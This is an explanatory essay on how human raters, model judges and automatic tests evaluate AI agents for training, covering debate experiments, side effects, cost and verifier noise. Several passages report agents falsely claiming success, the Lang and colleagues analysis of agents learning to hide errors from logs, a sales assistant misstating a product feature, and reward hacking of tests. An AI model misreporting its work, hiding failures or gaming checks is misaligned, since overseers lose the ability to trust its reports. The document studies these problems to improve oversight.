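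Shared help can also make raters agree without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small test in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and the narrower range might reflect better information. But a laboratory that measured only agreement would count the narrower range as an improvement whether or not the ratings had become more accurate.

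Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people only the parts the model was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY but lowered it by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. It did not help people detect deception. For example, the model split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening and never asked whether the speaker was acting suspiciously. The 122 questions came from eight sources, so the results for each source are uncertain. Still, a rater who receives subtasks from a model depends on the model to ask the right questions.

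### Letting two models argue

A rater who lacks knowledge cannot easily tell a single critic's good objections from its bad ones. In debate, a second model argues for the opposite answer and can expose mistakes in the first model's case. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 non-specialists across five experiments. The claims concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

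Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a net gain of 15 people if 92 took part in this condition, as the percentages imply. When a single model argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy did not change meaningfully (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Agents that explain their own work pose a similar risk, because a one-sided explanation can sound informative without helping the listener find the truth.

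*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment with COVID-19 claims, also found better results with debate than with a single adviser. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions with debate and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

After debate, judges still chose the right one of two answers only 57.6% of the time, so right answers would receive, on average, 0.15 more reward than wrong ones. Even if the errors were random, training would need about 43 times as many labels as it would with perfect raters. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve it. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the judgements. If a laboratory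 kept only those, it would lose nearly three-quarters of its labels, and a quarter of the rest would still be wrong.

These were short debates about claims that specialists could settle. Nobody asked the participants to follow a dispute about step 140 of a trace.

### What non-specialists can still check

The table shows how often the majority answer of unaided non-specialists was correct in Xu and colleagues' study. These results give a rough idea of where ordinary knowledge is no longer enough.

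| Type of question | Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a hidden aim in a conversation | Hidden Agenda | 83.3% |
| Short factual questions | SimpleQA Verified | 81.7% |
| Questions that require web searches | FACTS Search | 69.4% |
| Hard questions about a long text | QuALITY | 61.1% |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | 44.3% |
| Sabotage by AI agents | SHADE-Arena | 42.2% |
| Expert-level academic questions | Humanity's Last Exam | 12.5% |

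The numbers are not directly comparable, because only some of the questions were multiple choice. Participants also had to answer the questions themselves, which is often harder than checking an answer. Someone who could not find a fact may easily confirm it once an agent supplies the source. The SHADE-Arena result is the most relevant to agents. People noticed warning signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the model was better at catching sabotage hidden in routine operations.

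Non-specialists with enough time can therefore judge many everyday agent tasks, provided that they look at the result and not just the agent's account of it. They can open a booking to check the date, compare a price with the shop's page, try out a simple app or read the source behind a claim. Judging a legal memo, a nursing plan or a change to specialised software requires a professional background. GDPval suggests that someone from the right occupation needs an hour or two to judge such work, and a specialist in a neighbouring field may not be able to replace them.

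Automatic checks need this knowledge too, but an expert can supply it once per task instead of once per attempt. APPS has an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people who had no time limit, and a program can run them on every attempt. This is an advantage over human ratings when an expert can turn the requirements into tests. But Patwardhan and colleagues relied on human comparisons because GDPval's tasks were difficult to grade automatically. A laboratory that stops using expert raters for such work still needs another way to tell good results from ones that only look good.

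## Side effects and later consequences that a rater cannot see

Even an expert with unlimited time can misjudge an attempt if the record of it is wrong. In the first Magentic-UI study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the participant whose pizza order failed had also added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log's report that the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

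Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the missing item. The participant could have checked the cart in the browser, but a rater who later receives only the log cannot.

The pizza order was already wrong when the participant checked it, but other problems appear only later. An agent may book a hotel that closes before the guest arrives, or write code that works today but that nobody can extend next year. Even with a perfect record of the attempt, a rater can only guess whether such problems will occur.

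### When the record is wrong or incomplete

A trace can omit a change because the software never reported it or because the developers chose not to show it. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that commercial agent systems often show high-level reasoning but limit access to execution details and internal state. A rater of such a system mostly reads what the agent wrote about its own work.

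Model judges can also accept an agent's false account of what it did. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and a model judge accepted the claim. In another attempt, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, which the judge also accepted.

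### What experts counted as side effects

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts by web agents built on four language models. The tasks included shopping, posting on forums, finding routes and updating records in office software. Six experts who do research on web agents divided up the attempts. For each one, an expert looked through the screenshots, actions and reasoning, then answered three questions:

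- Did the agent achieve the goal?
- Did it take unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects?
- Did it loop through actions that made no progress?

An agent that bought several irrelevant products when the user wanted one would get a side-effect label even if it also bought the right one. If the screenshots were not enough, the experts could open the website or its accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on a page.

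A second expert also answered the questions for GPT-4o's attempts on WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks. The two experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time, but this figure does not measure their agreement on side effects. A similar percentage for side effects would mean little, because side effects were rare. The published results imply that experts found them in 72 of the 1,106 attempts that Lù and colleagues used for testing judges, or 6.5%. Two people who each flagged 6.5% of attempts at random would agree about 88% of the time.

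The true rate of side effects could be higher or lower than 6.5%. The question was about actions that could cause harm, so some flagged attempts may have caused none. The labels also leave out side effects that an expert could not suspect from the record, such as when an ordinary click silently changes a setting on another page.

### Model judges on side effects

Lù and colleagues asked several model judges the same three questions. They scored the judges partly with F1, a measure that falls when a judge misses real cases and also when it raises false alarms:

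$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct flags}}{\text{all flags} + \text{all real cases}}$$

The counts in this table follow from the published percentages. The first row is a hypothetical judge that flags every attempt.

| Judge | Side effects found, out of 72 | Attempts flagged, out of 1,106 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 72 | 1,106 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 66 | about 860 | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | about 180 | 20% |

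GPT-4o found nearly all the side effects, but only because it flagged more than three-quarters of the attempts. A laboratory that penalised every flagged attempt would mostly penalise attempts that had no side effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised far fewer false alarms but missed about two-thirds of the side effects.

Newer judges do better but are still poor at detecting side effects. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, gave 292 of these attempts to four judges: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. Their F1 scores were 27% to 34% on side effects, compared with 84% to 90% on loops.

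Only 19 of the 292 attempts had side effects, so these scores are imprecise. Suppose a judge flags 21 attempts and is right about six of them. Its F1 is 30%, and replacing one false flag with a correct one would raise it to 35%. A difference of one or two attempts could explain the whole range from 27% to 34%.

Loops are also much more common than side effects, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. In the full test set, experts found loops in about 53% of attempts, so a judge that flagged everything would get an F1 of 69% on loops but only 12% on side effects. The judges beat both baselines, but the gap between their two scores exaggerates how much better they are at spotting loops.

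Loops should still be easier to recognise than side effects. If an agent clicks a disabled button ten times, the trace contains ten identical clicks. To recognise a side effect, a judge has to know what the task required and what each action changed. Subramanian gave the judges a list of steps, with the agent's reasoning cut to 400 characters per step, and part of the final page's accessibility tree, but no screenshots. The experts had screenshots, so the judges may have missed some side effects for lack of information. A model with the full record might score higher.

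### Inspecting the final state

A rater can also ignore the individual actions and inspect what the agent left behind. *CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for 272 attempts at desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a system setting. Each attempt had fewer than 25 steps, partly to keep annotation manageable.

An attempt counted as a success only if the computer's final state matched the instruction and the agent caused no unintended changes that someone would have to correct. An extra click on the desktop was acceptable because it left nothing to repair. An agent that filled in the right spreadsheet cell but erased another would fail under these rules. Lù and colleagues would ask about the erased cell separately, so the same attempt could count as successful with a side effect. A reward based only on their success label would not discourage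 the erasure.

The final screen shows only part of the final state. In one task, the agent had to compress a picture to under 600 kilobytes with an image editor. The agent succeeded, but none of the screenshots showed the file size, so a model judge working from screenshots could not confirm the result.

This was the only one of 53 errors by the study's best single judge that came from missing information. The others came from faulty reasoning, misread screens, misunderstood actions and ignorance of the software. The count may understate the problem of missing information, because it includes an error only if the judge's verdict differs from the human label. If an agent changed a file that neither the annotator nor the judge looked at, both would approve the attempt and the count would record no error.

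Adding judges does not solve this either. Lin and colleagues found that requiring three model judgements to agree raised the share of accepted attempts that were really successful from 82.9% to 89.8%. But if the screenshots don't show the file size, none of the three judgements can be based on it. Lin and colleagues suggest combining model judges with scripts, which can read a file's size directly. A person at the computer could also check the size in a few seconds.

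### When hiding a failure pays

Gaps in the record do more harm in training than in evaluation, because an agent can learn to exploit them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out how this happens. Let $s$ be everything that happened in an attempt and $G(s)$ its true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log, and has to guess what lies behind it. The belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the probability the rater gives to each possible course of events $s'$ after seeing the log. The rater then judges the attempt by its expected value:

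$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

If the rater compares attempts on this basis and a reward model learns from those comparisons in the usual way, it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant. Training then favours the agent whose attempts look best on average.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The newest version of a program installs correctly half the time. A successful installation is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5 because the user will take longer to repair it. The agent could instead install an older version that always works and is worth 2.

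A successful installation prints a confirmation whether or not the agent hides errors. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, worth −5, and an 80% chance that it installed nothing, worth 0. The rater's estimate is therefore $0.2 \times (-5) + 0.8 \times 0 = -1$.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater judges it |
|---|---|---|
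| Installs the older version | 2 | 2 |
| Tries the newest version and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Tries the newest version and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs nothing | 0 | −1 |

Hiding an error makes the failure worse, but it raises the rater's estimate of that failure from −4 to −1. The agent that hides its errors earns 2.5 points on average, while the agent that avoids them by choosing the older version earns 2. Training would therefore favor hiding errors, even though it is the second-worst option.

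The result depends on how suspicious the rater is. If $q$ is the rater's probability that an empty log conceals a failure, hiding errors earns $3 - 2.5q$ on average, which is more than 2 whenever $q$ is below 40%. Raters with the same log and the same belief would share this error, so collecting more comparisons would not remove it.

An agent shows what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation if it gets a higher rating than the truly best agent and raters overestimate its work more than they would the best agent's. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone.

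Making raters more suspicious can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a successful installation prints nothing unless the agent turns on detailed logging. A rater who assumes that no output means no work was done will reward the agent for producing long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent sacrifices real value to prove that it did the job. Under their assumptions, the agent that training selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if it is not truly the best and the truly best agent does not also get the top rating.

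The tests of the theory used a simulated rater in very small environments. In the example with hidden errors, the agent changed its behaviour exactly where the calculation predicted. Real raters do not calculate expected values as neatly as the simulated one, and nobody measured how often people suspect a hidden failure behind an empty log. The theory shows that honest, consistent raters can teach an agent to hide failures, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

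A laboratory that knew what its raters believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four test cases where the ordinary method had chosen the wrong behaviour. The corrected method chose the right one in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. In that case and in the failed one, the comparisons did not contain enough information to determine which behaviour the rater really wanted.

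A simpler remedy is to audit the computers behind a sample of empty logs. This could teach raters that the agent always tries the newest version and hides its errors. They would then treat every empty log as a hidden failure worth −5, and their average estimate would be 0.5, which is correct. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining expensive judgements based on full observations with cheap ones based on partial observations. Like other labels, though, audits would go out of date as the agent changed.

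### Better records and automatic checks

Many changes are invisible to raters only because nobody gave them a way to see them. A laboratory could show the rater the shopping cart, or list every file the agent created, deleted or altered. Such a list could be much shorter than the trace. The best objection to the premise about unseen effects is that the problem lies in the record, and a better record would help a person as well as a program.

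Given the same information as a person, a program can check more of it. It can compare every file before and after each of 512,000 attempts, or search a database with a million rows. A person could do this for only a few attempts and would probably look at only some of the files. But the program helps only if its author thought to check the right things.

WebArena and its visual counterpart, VisualWebArena, check an agent's work in four ways: comparing its answer with an expected text, testing the contents of a web page, using questions to check an image on a page, and comparing the final web address with the right one. If a task asks for the price of a printer, a text check will accept the correct price even if the agent also ordered the printer. Someone would have to add a test for new orders to catch this, and a separate test for each other unwanted change they could think of.

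A check could instead forbid all changes the task did not require. This would catch the order, but ordinary work also changes browsing histories, temporary files and the record of when someone last opened a document. The check's author would have to list every harmless change. If the list were incomplete, the check would reject agents that had done nothing wrong.

Existing checks already reject many good attempts for simpler reasons. Lù and colleagues compared rule-based checks with their experts' labels and found that the checks passed only 55.9% of the attempts the experts had labelled successful. In one task, a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent named the right park in a full sentence, but the check accepted only the words "Acadia National Park" and rejected the answer.

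Such mistakes can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, experts judged that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of its attempts and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%, while the checks gave success rates of 25.6% for GPT-4o and 29.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. The checks were stricter than the model judges, but experts still judged about 16% of the attempts that passed the checks to be failures. These results don't measure how well the checks detect side effects, but they show that people who write a check often fail to anticipate the different forms of a correct answer, and unwanted changes are usually harder to anticipate.

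A check of the final state can also miss side effects that a reader of the trace would see. Suppose an agent makes a private folder public, copies a document from it to an outside website and makes the folder private again. The folder is the same before and after, so comparing the two states shows no difference, but the trace contains all three actions. To catch this kind of side effect, a laboratory would need a person, a model or a program to examine the agent's actions.

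### Judging before the consequences

Some outcomes are missing from both the trace and the final state because they have not happened yet. A careful rater can catch a hotel booked for the wrong night by comparing the dates, but cannot tell from the record that the hotel will later cancel the room. A test can confirm that new code works, but how hard the code is to maintain becomes clear only when someone has to change it.

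Raters can still try to predict later consequences. An experienced engineer who sees the same calculation copied into nine files can expect that someone will eventually update some copies and miss others. Specialists can foresee more of the consequences, so the premise about late outcomes overlaps with the one about expertise. In the earlier formula from Assmus and colleagues, showing the evaluator longer segments reduces the error from guessing what comes next, but once the agent stops, there is nothing more to show.

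In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human ratings have a basic weakness, which they call "prejudgement". An expert decides whether an agent's action, such as a piece of health advice, is good before anyone has seen its effect, so the reward depends on what the expert expects to happen. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits how good the agent can become, because it cannot discover better strategies that raters fail to appreciate.

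"Welcome to the Era of Experience" recommends rewards based on measured effects. A health assistant might learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. People can also supply such rewards by reporting what happened to them, such as whether a cake they ate tasted good. The paper therefore objects only to human judgements made before the effects are known.

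The argument is strongest when a good action looks bad. Suppose reorganising a piece of code would halve the number of later bugs, but raters think it is a waste of time. They would prefer attempts that leave the code alone, and a reward model trained on their preferences would learn to penalise the better strategy.

The case against human raters is less convincing when people can recognise a good result that they could not have produced. Raters in the 2017 experiments taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without being able to demonstrate one. Human ratings limit an agent to what people can recognise, which may be well beyond what they can do.

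Prejudgement is also safer, because a doctor can reject a dangerous drug dose before any patient takes it. And a measured effect may cover only part of what people want. A language tutor rewarded for exam results might teach tricks for passing the exam while the student still can't hold a conversation.

### The price of waiting

Real consequences take time to appear. If training had to wait 30 days for the outcome of each batch of attempts, the earlier run with 1,000 updates would take 30,000 days, or about 82 years. A laboratory could instead collect outcomes in ten rounds and use a reward model in between, but that would still take 300 days, and the earliest labels would be long out of date by the end.

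Late outcomes also depend on things the agent did not control. If good advice leads to a good outcome 60% of the time and bad advice does so 40% of the time, the difference in average reward is 0.2, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. The laboratory would then need 25 times as many labels based on outcomes as labels from a perfect judge, by the formula used earlier for disagreement between raters. It would need only 2.2 times as many from raters who judge the advice immediately and are right 84% of the time.

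A rater's immediate judgement can teach an agent more efficiently than the real outcome, as long as raters' mistakes are random. If raters all underrate an effective strategy, their labels will train the agent to avoid it, whereas the real outcomes, though slow and noisy, would eventually show that it works.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

One way to avoid the wait is to simulate the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) presents Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they give feedback. Suppose an assistant tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. A customer who rates the conversation immediately may be pleased. If the simulation continues until the customer buys the television and discovers the problem, the rating will probably be much lower. The assistant then has a reason to be honest, even if the truth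 may disappoint the customer at first.

The researchers tested the method in simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people. Compared with ordinary training on immediate feedback, it significantly improved how useful the advice turned out to be, and user satisfaction remained high. Satisfaction alone would have been weak evidence of usefulness, since people can also be satisfied with a pleasing false answer until they act on it. The researchers also found evidence that the benefit carried over to tasks the model had not trained on.

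The method replaces the rater's forecast with the simulator's, which may also be wrong. If the simulator assumes that every hotel booking is honoured, the evaluator will never see a cancelled booking. An agent could also learn to give advice that works only in the simulation. The researchers tested the method on advice-giving, where an outcome may follow from a single decision. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may be insufficient for processes with many stages. Maintaining software over several years, with different people changing the code, is one such process.

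A laboratory could simulate some of the later consequences of an agent's code. It could give the finished code to a second agent, ask for a new feature, and measure how many changes the second agent needs and how many old tests break. A program could compute a reward from these measurements without human judgement. The reward's accuracy would depend on whether the chosen feature resembled the changes that real users later wanted.

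### When a check runs

Most automatic checks run when the agent stops, so they cannot detect what happens next month any better than a rater can. A test suite can establish that code works on the tested inputs, which is a real effect in Silver and Sutton's sense. But the person who wrote the tests is still predicting whether passing them will matter to users.

Running the code can reveal a fault that an expert reader would miss, so it would go too far to call both testing and expert review "prejudgement". Tests have the greatest advantage in finding immediate faults, such as a wrong total or a crash. An experienced reviewer may forecast maintainability better than a test suite that never examines how the code is organised.

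A laboratory could also easily rerun programs later, for example to check a week after each booking whether the reservation still exists, or to monitor how often new code fails in use. Training would usually have moved on from the agent that did the work by the time the results arrived. The results could still show which early judgements, by people or programs, had predicted the outcome, and the laboratory could use the better ones to train its next agent.

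## How an automatic check compares with a human rater

With an environment-verified reward, an agent can learn from its attempts without anyone reading them. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent this way in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, using about 7,200 real software issues. Each issue came with a copy of the project and tests for the fix.

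### One update, step by step

The agent attempts each issue ten times, always starting from the same copy of the project. A program then runs the tests on the code that each attempt produced. An attempt that passes earns a reward of 1 and one that fails earns 0, with a deduction for attempts that take too many steps. Next, the training algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same issue by calculating its advantage:

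$$\hat A^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)} - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

Here $R^{(i)}$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar R$ is the average reward of the ten attempts, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model to make what the agent wrote in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and what it wrote in those with a negative advantage less likely.

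If three of the ten attempts pass, the average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.5 and each failing one about −0.65. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is +3, so a rare success counts for more. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the algorithm drops the group.

Tasks therefore can't be too easy or too hard. For a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training environments. Several wanted tasks that an agent could solve at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. The same comparison within groups also works outside coding, and *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes it for desktop and web tasks.

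Golubev and colleagues started with a model that solved 11% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. Fine-tuning on the model's own passing attempts raised this to 20%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 39%. Throughout, an attempt counted as a success if it passed the tests.

### One number for hours of work

The algorithm applies an attempt's advantage to everything the agent wrote during that attempt. If the agent spends 40 steps in the wrong folder before it fixes the bug, training reinforces those steps along with the fix. This partly evens out over many attempts, because agents also waste steps in attempts that fail.

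Longer tasks make feedback sparser when each whole attempt earns a single reward, whether a person or a program judges it. In the benchmark *SWE-Marathon* (2026), agents have 2 to 10 hours for tasks that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and each attempt still ends in one pass or fail. A pass or fail from a human would carry just as much information, and a person could also add a reason, for example that the login page works but the search does not.

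Researchers have tried to use the final result to assign credit to individual steps. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) does this using states that several attempts at a task share, such as the same web page. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* that this is harder in coding, because attempts often run to more than 100 turns and leave the project in different states.

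### What a check costs

If a suitable machine costs 20 cents an hour and the tests take five minutes, each automatic check costs less than 2 cents. Checking all 512,000 attempts in the earlier worked budget would cost about \$8,500, compared with \$6.5 million for people to read them at TRAIL's rates.

Most of the expense of an automatic check comes before training. The cheapest method reuses work that programmers have already done. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn changes from public Python projects into training environments. The agents set up each project and wrote a script to test it. The team kept an environment only if the tests failed on the old code and passed with the programmer's fix.

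This produced 45,320 environments for \$891,000, or just under \$20 each. Many were too easy or impossible to solve. Fu and colleagues spent another \$576,000 on running agents in the environments and selecting useful ones, which left about 9,000. The total cost was roughly \$163 per environment kept.

Custom tasks cost more. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted \$200 to \$2,000 per task, and occasionally \$20,000 for complex software work. Tasks that involve a website or an app also need a working copy of it. SemiAnalysis puts the price at about \$20,000 per website and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about \$300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Developers can use one copy for hundreds of tasks, however.

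These prices look less extreme next to the cost of the attempts. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate that an attempt at a typical task would soon use 500,000 tokens, which would cost \$7.50 at the retail price of a leading model. With 64 attempts per task, a training run costs \$480 per task, or \$2,400 if the task is used five times. Their company sells training environments, so they have an interest in persuading laboratories to pay more for tasks, but the arithmetic is easy to redo with other assumptions.

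At 320 attempts per task, a \$2,000 task costs \$6.25 per attempt and a \$200 task costs 63 cents. For 512,000 attempts, the share of the building cost is between \$0.3 million and \$3.2 million. That is less than reading every trace would cost, but not clearly less than the \$0.5 million for 20,000 comparisons and a reward model, unless each trace takes an expert hours to read. These figures somewhat overstate the extra cost of checks, because a laboratory that used human raters would still have to pay for the tasks and for copies of apps.

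### The people behind the check

When a program computes the reward, people still make judgements, but about each task instead of each attempt. For *AgencyBench* (2026), a benchmark of 138 tasks, 20 experts wrote the instructions, the required outputs, the rubrics and the scoring scripts. Four other experts then reviewed each task, and all four had to approve it.

Reviewing rubric criteria can take a lot of judgement. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a set of office tasks, experts reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 rubric criteria, without looking at any agent's work. They recommended 3,842 edits, removals, mergers or splits, about one for every eight criteria.

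Trying the tasks is another way to find mistakes in them. *APEX-Agents* (2026) covers professional work such as banking, consulting and law. Experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch, taking 1.37 hours on average. This revealed a minor problem with the instructions, rubric or data in 10% of the tasks.

A mistake in an automatic check affects more of the training than a single rater's mistake. A rater who misjudges one attempt produces one wrong label, while a test that rejects a valid solution rejects it across all 320 attempts at the task. OpenAI warns that tests from real projects can be too strict in this way, because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to accept every correct one. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and removed tasks whose results varied. This catches unstable tests but misses tests that are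 wrong every time.

### Five conditions for easy checking

In a 2025 essay, Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that a task is easier to train an AI on when it is easier to verify. He lists five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
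4. Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Some tasks, such as planning a holiday, have no objectively correct result, and neither a rater nor a program can settle what makes a good one. A test program is much faster and easier to scale. A rater takes minutes or hours, and a laboratory that wants more ratings at once has to find more people. Some test suites also take longer than a few seconds, but a laboratory can run them on thousands of machines.

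Human raters have an advantage in giving continuous reward. A rater can say which of two working programs is better, while an ordinary test suite gives both a 1. Wei notes that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a continuous score, but that average measures how often the agent passes and does not rank two solutions that both passed.

Noise is harder to compare, because a program can give the same wrong answer every time. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a check by two error rates. It accepts a share $\rho_0$ of wrong solutions and rejects a share $\rho_1$ of right ones. The difference in average reward between right and wrong solutions, which was $1 - 2e$ for a rater, is then

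$$1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$$

A rater who errs 16% of the time in both directions accepts 84% of right solutions and 16% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.68. For an automatic check that accepts 5% of wrong solutions and rejects 25% of right ones, the difference is 0.70, so it separates right from wrong about as well as the rater. Error rates of this size are realistic. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based check marked wrong were right.

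Their formula treats errors as random, but a test that misses one kind of bug misses it every time. An agent can learn to exploit this, just as it can learn to exploit an error that all raters share. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to this kind of reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task.

### When checking is as hard as doing

The case for automatic checks depends on checking being easier than doing the task, and Wei gives examples where it is not. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing the diet would take years.

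Wei suggests doing some of the work in advance, for example by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Preparing a check may take longer than doing the task once, but it is worthwhile because the agent will attempt the task hundreds of times.

No practical number of tests, however carefully prepared, can prove that a program has no security holes, although one failing input is enough to prove that it is faulty. A human reviewer can't prove the absence of holes either, but both a reviewer and an automatic check can often confirm a particular hole once someone has found it. So when a requirement covers every possible input, replacing people with tests makes checking faster but still leaves a gap that an agent could exploit.

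### Rater and check on each premise

| Premise | Human rater | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Often about half an hour per trace, and the cost recurs with every attempt | Cents per attempt, after an initial cost that is often \$200 to \$2,000 per task |
| Attention | Misses errors in long traces and in work that looks reasonable | Runs every test on every attempt, but covers nothing beyond the tests |
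| Consistency | High for verdicts with written criteria, lower for preferences and faulty steps | Nearly perfect if the tests are stable, including when they are wrong |
| Expertise | Needed for every attempt | Needed once per task, if an expert can turn the requirements into tests |
| Side effects | Can notice an unexpected change, if the record shows it | Can compare every file, but someone has to specify which changes are unwanted |
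| Late outcomes | Can predict them, with errors | Can measure them only if someone runs the check again later |

An automatic check is most clearly better than a human rater in that it costs less and avoids lapses of attention. Whether it also has an advantage in expertise depends on the task. A good reviewer may judge side effects and late outcomes better than a program that tests only the final state.

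### Patches that pass the tests

Merge decisions in software projects let us directly compare tests with skilled reviewers. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and said whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. Nothing indicated whether a person or an AI had written the patches.

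Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when graded by maintainers than by tests (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

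Some rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not measure. Others failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which tests are meant to catch, so taste alone does not explain the gap.

The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid patch. Maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. By contrast, Lù and colleagues found that automatic checks for web agents rejected many valid attempts. Neither result gives an error rate for automatic checks in general.

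METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. The models had one try, while a human contributor can revise a patch after feedback. The maintainers worked without their usual automated tools. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better. The reviewers had an easier job than the rater of a long trajectory, because they knew the projects well and read finished changes, and the original human fixes averaged only about 17 lines. The study shows that experts reviewing short, finished work can see faults that tests miss, but it doesn't show that they would find them in a trace of several hundred steps.

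Better checks can cover some of what maintainers want. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark on which more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours per task. They used tests, along with rubrics that also cover style and unnecessary changes, to define what they would merge. Cognition, which makes coding agents, reports an 81% lower false positive rate than on SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark. At \$100 an hour, 40 hours would cost \$4,000, twice the top of the usual price range for a training task.

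### Model judges and rubrics

A program can run a test but can't easily decide whether code is needlessly complicated. A model judge can try to decide this using a rubric, and the reward is a weighted sum of the items it marks as met. *CM2* (2026) uses such checklists to train agents that call tools in conversations with users. Each item applies to a particular turn, so the agent receives feedback on each turn as well as on the whole conversation.

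Judges can also work alongside tests. On some tasks in *SWE-Marathon*, a judge agent operates the finished app to check its interface. The final reward is the lower of the test score and the judge's score, so an app earns nothing if it fails its tests or has an unusable interface.

In the system built by Dong and colleagues, an agent makes 16 attempts at each coding task, and a judge then ranks the attempts that passed. The judge can read all the trajectories and patches, inspect the project and run further checks. It scores each passing attempt on its approach, precision, side effects, consistency with the project and avoidance of unnecessary changes.

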